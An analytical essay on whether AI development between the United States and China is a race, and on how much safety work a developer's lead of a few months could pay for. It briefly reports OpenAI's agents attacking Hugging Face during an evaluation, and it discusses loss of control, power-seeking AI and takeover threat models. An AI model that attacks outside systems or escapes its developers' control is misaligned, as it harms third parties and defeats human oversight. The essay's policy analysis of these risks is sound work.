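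The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race for global dominance began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. But China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. It has since put large sums into the industry and told its leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. These steps show that China considers AI strategically important, but not that it has a crash programme to build superintelligence. Germany similarly ran small reactor experiments during the war without a crash programme to build a bomb.

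Complacency would also be a mistake. In 2022 the Bulletin article reassured readers that the United States and its allies dominated in chips, top research and talent. Two and a half years later, DeepSeek was four months behind OpenAI on one important method. A country's progress in AI is unusually hard to judge from outside, because software progress is much easier to fake than a fleet of missiles.

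### Who promoted the race story

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes almost a decade of lobbying that invoked a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas like facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI and the software company Palantir had both used China to argue for a bigger military AI budget. Scale AI won a contract worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

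Companies have also used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds this idea throughout the big developers' responses to the government's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Google, for example, wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". A lobbyist for a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that different rules in every state would slow America down in its race with China. The argument did not always succeed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a bill.

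Aschenbrenner has a financial interest too. Shortly after publishing his essays, he started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. It invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which should do well if governments and companies act on his advice.

This evidence gives readers a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't refute it. A person who expected an enormous expansion of AI would invest in data centres, and a company that feared China would say so to Congress. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supported research groups that shaped President Biden's policy on China. Two Axios reporters wrote that Biden's senior officials talked privately about little except keeping China from winning in AI. This suggests the officials were sincere, since people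 seldom repeat a slogan in private just because it is useful, but they could still have been wrong.

The missile gap shows why motives are a poor guide to the truth. The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and stood to get the money for American ones. The Army and Navy gave lower estimates, but they were competing with the Air Force for the same budget. Only satellite photographs settled who was right.

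A false belief that countries are racing can also start a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more and seems to confirm the original fear. Mateusz makes the same point about the proposed Manhattan Project for AI, which might lead China to start its own if the United States went ahead. He cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who noticed that the commission had offered no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

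### If superintelligence would be decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and conclude that racing to build it would be self-defeating.

One reason is the risk of war, since a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong motive to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories first. The leader would be safe if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the two would not be racing. The leader might try to keep its project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it hoped to win, but in a race that close the leader would have no spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

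A superintelligence that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too quickly for rivals to respond, which would also leave its developers very little time to keep their safeguards up to date.

Success could also damage the winner's political system. Whoever controlled the superintelligence could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad, and a project built quickly and in secret would escape normal oversight. Most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned what it was only when he became president. American democracy survived, but unlike the bomb, superintelligence might be very useful for ruling Americans.

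The atomic monopoly supports the warning about theft better than the warning about war. The Soviet Union stole what it could from the American bomb programme and built its own bomb, rather than attacking the programme. But it had no means of destroying American laboratories in 1945, whereas China could strike American data centres today with missiles or computer attacks.

Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid this race because it is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

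The result depends on the value of winning alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would do better to hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. At 12, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner in effect sets this value high, because he expects a free country to use its victory well and keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman set it low because of the dangers they describe.

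Inspections matter in both accounts. In another example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It races because it thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. If inspectors could cut the 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer. Aschenbrenner doubts that any treaty could achieve this, because a country that secretly broke it might need only a few months' lead. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That has become harder to believe since 2024, because the leading companies now sell versions of their most capable systems to ordinary customers.

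### If nobody can win for good

Other critics doubt that AI will be decisive. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander says people remember the race for the atomic bomb because a country either has the bomb or does not, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. With most technologies, including stealth aircraft and probably AI, a country that is two years behind has a somewhat worse version. The exception would be an AI that improved itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight.

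Alexander uses this exception against people who dismiss the dangers of AI but still want to hurry. A delay of a year or two does little harm if AI is an ordinary technology, and AI powerful enough to make the race urgent is also powerful enough to make losing control of it a serious worry. This is a good reply to anyone who treats AI as decisive when arguing for speed but as ordinary when discussing its dangers. It doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner, who takes both the power and the danger seriously.

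The contrast between bombs and other technologies is less sharp than Alexander suggests. The Soviet Union had a bomb in 1949 but for years could not threaten many American cities with it. A small difference in AI can matter a lot in computer security, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. In early 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Alexander also claims that electricity left the balance of power unchanged, which is doubtful if Ding is right that the countries that adopt such technologies most widely rise.

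Arbel and Tokson argue that AI is too easy to copy for anyone to keep a long lead. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers can also train a model on a rival model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this to its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. But AI also depends on advanced chips, which are much harder to make, so a developer can quickly copy a rival's idea and still lack the computing power to use it as widely.

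They also doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because returns usually diminish and the supply of chips and electricity would limit growth. They expect a follower to catch up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves. This holds only if the leader has slowed by then. Otherwise, its lead in capability may keep growing.

Being behind can be dangerous even in a race with no finish line. *AI Race*, by Prasad and Welch, calls AI an "indefinite race", in which each country's position matters all the time and any loss can be reversed. Their example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. They say Germany had four dreadnoughts to Britain's two in 1908, but those must be ships ordered for that year, because Germany had none in service until October 1909. The error doesn't change the larger point, which is that a country with the weaker fleet,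 or the weaker AI, is vulnerable for as long as the weakness lasts.

Prasad and Welch fear that if China briefly caught up in AI, it might attack Taiwan before the chance passed. One of their examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected to grow more dependent on its enemy. But Japan was the weaker side and expected to become weaker still. Its decision is a better warning of what China might do if it were falling behind than if it had caught up.

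### Nuclear arms control

The historian Ferguson (2026) warns of that danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, comparing the present with the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Anthropic estimates that others will match Mythos within six to 18 months, and it wants American policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson thinks China may conclude that waiting is dangerous and try to take control of the waters around Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made. He wants the United States and China to agree on arms control now and stop systems as capable as Mythos from spreading. He also wants AI companies to agree to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public.

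His own history makes the plan look difficult. He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its forces until it had caught up, so agreements had to wait until the 1970s. He argues that China should behave differently because it is behind and vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was too in 1946, and it preferred to build its own bomb.

An earlier agreement supports his case better than the ones he stresses. In 1963 the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting nuclear tests, although the United States had about seven times as many warheads. Five years later, still behind, it agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither treaty limited the size of its arsenal. A country that is behind may therefore accept rules on dangerous conduct that don't keep it behind. For AI, such rules might cover testing, accident reports and keeping dangerous systems away from criminals, without capping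 China's capabilities.

The comparison is weakest on verification. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, and a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and anyone who steals a model can copy it at almost no cost. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a growing view that governments should monitor chips and data centres instead, because these are physical, scarce and large. Such monitoring might reveal a huge training run, but it could not show what the finished system can do.

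Nuclear history has only one set of treaties between two main rivals, so nobody can tell how much of the treaties' success was luck. Ferguson also notes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors, and that the share of electricity from nuclear power has fallen since the 1990s. He blames this partly on political overreactions to a few accidents. A clumsy agreement on AI could likewise leave military uses in place and restrict peaceful ones.

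### Feature by feature

The table rates each technology on the features these arguments rely on. The ratings are judgements, and those for AI are the least certain.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | Moon landing | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | Partial: the first test was clear, but the contest went on | Clear | None | Disputed: only if one system can bring lasting dominance |
| Ease of copying | Low: four years, even with a stolen design | Very low: no second country has landed people | High for the science, but wide use took decades | High for methods, low for advanced chips |
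| Visibility of progress | Low before a test, high after it | High for launches, low for Soviet plans | High | Medium: outsiders see released products but not internal systems |
| Private developers | Low: companies worked under government control | Low: companies worked for NASA | High | High |
| Shared accident risk | Medium: fallout crossed borders | Very low: mostly the crews and launch workers | Low: mostly users and workers | Possibly very high, if developers lose control |
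| Self-reinforcing progress | None | None | Weak: electricity improved factories but did no research | Growing: AI already helps to build AI, but how far this goes is unknown |

None of the three earlier technologies matches AI on most of these features. Electricity is most like AI in who develops it and how widely it can be used, but it never endangered people far from the wires. The bomb is more like AI in its military importance and danger, but governments owned it and could decide to stop building it.

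The ratings for finish line and self-reinforcing progress depend on each other. If AI's help with AI research stays modest, or if all developers share the benefit, the race will probably continue without a final winner. If that help becomes very powerful and one developer can keep it private, the race may have a finish line, and we can't infer from the history of the bomb or electricity how it would end.

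## How much safety could a lead in AI pay for?

The best closed AI models are about four to seven months ahead of the best open ones, and the leading American companies are usually closer together than that. In the great-power races, the median lag was between ten months and three years, so AI developers have shorter leads than most of the governments that led those races. How much safety work a developer can do in that time depends on whether it has to stop development to do it and on what its rivals do meanwhile.

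### How long the leads are

A claim that someone is "months ahead" in AI may compare two companies, the United States with China, or closed models with open ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access.

The gap between open and closed models is the best measured of the three. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

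Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five to eight months behind.

In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its first estimate of how far open models trail the leading ones in hacking ability. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as a four-month-old Anthropic model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in hacking for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures don't show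 whether the gap widened after July.

| Ability tested | Lag of open models | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The true gap in general capability is probably larger than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for private tests run the models badly.

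Capability can also differ greatly even when the lag is short. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. An open model that in June matched a model from February was four months behind by that measure, but may have been much further from matching the April models.

The gaps between companies are smaller and less stable. Epoch AI found that first place on its index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Some of those changes may be measurement error. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about a quarter of a point above Gemini 3 Pro, which was three weeks older, but the margin of error around each score spans about ten points.

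The gap between America and China is the hardest to measure. Most leading open models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, so people often use the lag between open and closed models to estimate China's lag behind America. The two lags would differ if a Chinese company had a much stronger model that it had not released, or if an American company released its best model for anyone to download. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

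### What narrows the leads and what widens them

A follower can train its model on answers from a leader's model, as Anthropic says three Chinese companies did with its models. This works only once the leader lets customers use the model. A thief can get the model itself by copying its weights, even before its release. If the leader releases the model openly, anyone can have it for free. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, cites a count in which 66% of the large general-purpose models released in 2023 were open, up from 44% in 2022.

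Ideas also spread when researchers move. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had a first degree from a Chinese university, and many AI specialists change jobs often. A contract can stop them from passing on an employer's secrets, but not from using the general skills they learned there.

By Abiri's figures, the United States, the leader, has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. He reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell about tenfold in two years, from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. If costs kept falling at that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach each level of capability about two years after the leader. The measured lag is much shorter, so copying, faster gains in efficiency or better use of chips must account for most of the difference. The calculation is rough, because no country puts all its chips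 into one model. Even a follower that matches the leader's best model may have too few chips to get as much research out of it.

The real gap between the leader and its rivals can be wider than the gap between their public models, because the leader may have models it hasn't released, as when Anthropic held back Mythos. But rivals may be holding models back too.

### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead and wants to do safety work that takes *w* months. A share *p* of the work can run alongside development without slowing it. For every month the leader loses, the rival loses a fraction *q* of a month. The lead that remains is

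*L* − *w*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With a lead of six months, the formula gives these results:

| Case | 2 months of safety work | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development stops for all of it, and the rival keeps its pace | 4 months ahead | level | 6 months behind |
| Half of it runs in parallel | 5 ahead | 3 ahead | level |
| The rival loses one month for every three | 4.7 ahead | 2 ahead | 2 behind |
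| Half runs in parallel, and the rival loses one month for every three | 5.3 ahead | 4 ahead | 2 ahead |
| The rival slows just as much | 6 ahead | 6 ahead | 6 ahead |
| Development stops, and the rival works a quarter faster meanwhile | 3.5 ahead | 1.5 behind | 9 behind |

The most safety work a leader can do without losing first place is *L* divided by (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *L* is its lead in months, *p* is the share of safety work done in parallel with development, and *q* is the share of time the rival loses. If half the work runs in parallel and the rival loses one month in every three, a six-month lead allows 18 months of safety work and a two-month lead allows six. A company two months ahead could then do as much safety work as a company six months ahead that has to stop development to do it and whose rival never slows.

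Nobody has measured *q*. It should be above zero if the rival learns from the leader's released models, because the rival will have less to copy when the leader slows down. In Gan's model, the other labs also slowed down when one of them did. But a rival that sees a chance to take the lead might speed up instead, as in the last row.

The amount of work that can run in parallel is also limited. Testers can prepare their methods early, but they can't fully test a model that doesn't exist yet. Some problems take time to appear, like the dangerous abilities that OpenAI's testers found only after two months with GPT-4.

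A leader loses much less by delaying releases than by delaying research. Suppose a company tests every model for two months before release. If it keeps developing the next model during testing, every release comes two months late, so a six-month lead falls to four months and stays there. If the next model has to wait for each test to finish, the company loses two months per generation, and the six-month lead is gone after three generations.

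Testing a model before release doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so delaying the release could not have prevented the attack. If the main danger comes from models that developers use internally, some of the more expensive kind of delay may be necessary.

### When AI speeds up the research

If AI makes everyone's research four times faster and the progress is shared, a six-month lead shrinks to a month and a half. How much safety work the leader can then do before the rival catches up depends on how much AI speeds up that work. This table assumes that the leader pauses development to do the work and that the rival keeps its new, faster pace.

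| Speed of safety work | Work that takes 2 months today | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 months behind | 4.5 behind | 10.5 behind |
| Twice as fast | 0.5 ahead | 1.5 behind | 4.5 behind |
| Four times as fast | 1 ahead | level | 1.5 behind |

If safety work speeds up fourfold along with development, the leader can do as much of it as before, even though every margin is a quarter as long. The danger is that safety work speeds up less than development. AI can probably write tests and search through their results much faster than people can, but it can do less to shorten the time needed to build a secure data centre, watch how customers use a product or negotiate with a foreign government.

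If developers keep their discoveries private, the lead stays at six months. If safety work is four times as fast, a job that takes a year today would take three months, and the leader would still be three months ahead.

Each month of delay also gives up more progress once research is faster. A two-month halt during a fourfold speed-up would give up eight months of progress at today's pace. This is a reason to start early on safety work that doesn't need the later systems, such as protecting model weights and agreeing on rules for inspections. Other work may have to wait until researchers have more capable models to study.

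Aschenbrenner's case for using a lead as a safety margin depended on a country being two years ahead, and all the measured gaps are much shorter.

### Does giving up regulation buy a useful lead?

Some governments and companies would rather not give up any of their lead for safety. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if leads last, rules slow innovation enough to matter, and getting there first adds more security than rushing takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

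To show that leads don't last, he uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

But a smaller gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a shorter lag, because scores can't differ much once the best models answer most of a test's questions correctly. On Epoch's index, the lag of open models has not shrunk. It was four months in early 2026, compared with an average of three months in an earlier Epoch AI analysis of the period up to October 2025.

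Each new capability spreads within months, but the leaders stay ahead by producing new ones. Such a short lead is not enough for a government that plans to win first and write the rules afterwards, though it may be for a company selling subscriptions. If a government with a four-month lead slowed down to write the rules, its rivals would soon overtake it.

Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow innovation is mixed. He reports that Britain's financial regulator cut approval time for new products by 40% when it let firms test them under supervision. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they may have been better to begin with. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in 2012–2022, while approvals rose.

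These examples show that regulators can become faster, but a drug review of nearly ten months is still longer than any of the AI lags in the first table. China's rules delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months in 2023, which is as long as the lead in the worked example. Most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. The rules cover only products for the public, so a company can keep working on its next model while it waits.

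Abiri concedes that bad rules can do a lot of damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most. His evidence supports the modest claim that some safety rules use up little of a lead. A government still has to work out how long each proposed rule would delay development and what harm the rule would prevent.

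The security premise is weakest when followers release their models openly, because users can then bypass the safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI fears defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive them, and in October 2026 Epoch AI showed that the openly released GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A hacking ability that a leader rushes to develop may be available to criminals about half a year later.

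Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If Chinese developers would have reached the same ability on their own, slower progress at American companies would have delayed them less. Abiri's case is strongest where followers depend on copying the leader, because everyone then gets the technology sooner when the leader moves faster.

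### If a short lead could decide everything

The best reply to Abiri is that a lead of a few months may be enough if AI improves itself. In Bostrom's example, a leader six months ahead might advance far enough to stop its rival permanently.

Abiri answers that early rules have helped countries that follow them, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty is weak evidence about AI that improves itself. His better answer is that nobody may be able to recall or correct a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, so a mistake is hardest to undo in the situation where a short lead matters most. This still doesn't show that the leader should slow down if a less careful rival would then build the system first.

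In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three risks for the United States: China could overtake it, the race could cause a war, and both countries could lose control of the AI.

At most one country can win the race, and the country that started it may be overtaken.

They also argue that AI could make war more likely. Because AI is so hard to count, the two sides could honestly disagree about whose is better, and each might enter a crisis expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A country that feared a sudden attack might also let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a partial precedent with its "dead hand" system for retaliating after its leaders had been killed.

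Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over AI soon, because most politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see clear evidence of it. That disbelief also makes them less likely to prepare for a loss of control.

The risk that someone goes ahead with an unsafe system grows with the number of developers, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A leader that uses its whole lead to work on its own safety does not reduce the risk from the other four.

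The paper also disputes Aschenbrenner's idea of "cashing in" a lead for safety. A lead improves safety only if whoever holds it wants to use it that way, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would share human goals. This objection is weaker for companies, which currently hold the lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some time for safety in 2026.

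Rendall and colleagues don't estimate how likely each of the three risks is. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. However, AI could seek power without getting it. Someone who thinks that a loss of control is very unlikely and that a Chinese victory would be disastrous could accept all their reasoning and still want to race. Their argument is strongest as a reason to prefer safety measures that also lower the risk when somebody else is ahead.

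### What different safety measures cost in lead

| Measure | Effect on the lead | Who has to cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | May preserve more of it than it uses up | Nobody | Doesn't stop rivals from copying released models |
| Shared safety research | Little loss | Rivals have to use the results | Some methods also make models more capable |
| Verified mutual slowing | None among those who take part | All close rivals | Cheating, and developers outside the agreement |
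| Unilateral delay | Up to a month lost for each month of delay, or more if the rival speeds up | Nobody | A less careful rival may take over |

**Security against theft** is the only one of these measures that can lengthen the leader's lead. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a rival steals the leader's best model and wipes out a six-month lead. The expected loss is 0.6 months a year, so security that halves the chance of theft saves about nine days a year. The leader gains time overall if the security delays its work by less than that. If the chance of theft is 50%, halving it saves a month and a half a year. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats a rival that steals the weights as fully caught up, although it would still lack some of the leader's know-how and chips.

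Better security also keeps a dangerous model away from people who would remove its safeguards. But companies could use security as an excuse for secrecy, which would reduce safety by preventing outside researchers from checking their work.

Shared safety research helps even if the leader is overtaken. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first, its rival has the other 40%, and whichever builds it has a 20% chance of losing control of it. The leader then finds a method that halves the risk of losing control. If it keeps the method to itself, the overall risk falls to 14%. If it publishes the method and the rival uses it, the risk falls to 10%. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival uses it, the risk is 12%.

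Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of such a weapon, and the same should be true of superintelligence. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international meetings on AI safety as an early step.

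Sharing a safety method is harder when it also improves the product, because publishing it may give away some of the lead. Safer technology can also encourage rivals to race harder, as it does in some of the formal models. A company could publish its tests and accident records first, since these are less likely to make a rival's AI more capable.

**Verified mutual slowing** provides the most time without changing who is ahead, at least among the developers who join. Developers outside the agreement could overtake them. If the leading companies stopped for six months, a developer of open models that was four months behind and kept its usual pace would pass them after four months. If a third of its progress had come from copying the leaders, it would slow down and need six months. American policy may already have a similar gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for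 reviewing the hacking risks of new models covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

A lead makes imperfect inspections easier to accept. If inspectors need three months to notice that a follower is cheating, a leader with a six-month lead can resume work while it is still about three months ahead. Rivals who are level lack this protection. A leader may therefore be more willing to sign an agreement while it is still ahead, although the follower may refuse terms that keep it behind.

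Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell tenfold every two years, then after four years inspectors would have to watch for projects using a hundredth of the computing power. An agreement that relies on counting chips would therefore delay superintelligence for only a limited time.

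Scientists have managed a pause of this kind before. In the 1970s biologists stopped some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the dangers, and resumed work under containment rules. Abiri notes that the research has gone on for decades without a documented harm to public health. But those biologists were not working for two governments hostile to each other, and far less money depended on who finished first.

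**Unilateral delay** needs no agreement, so a worried company can start at once. It is also the measure most likely to lose the company its lead, especially if it stops research rather than releases. Delaying a release while giving defenders early access to the model gives them more time to repair the weaknesses it finds, and makes rivals wait longer before they can copy its answers. A company with only a few weeks' lead could delay a release in this way more easily than it could halt research, provided the model is safe enough to keep using inside the company.
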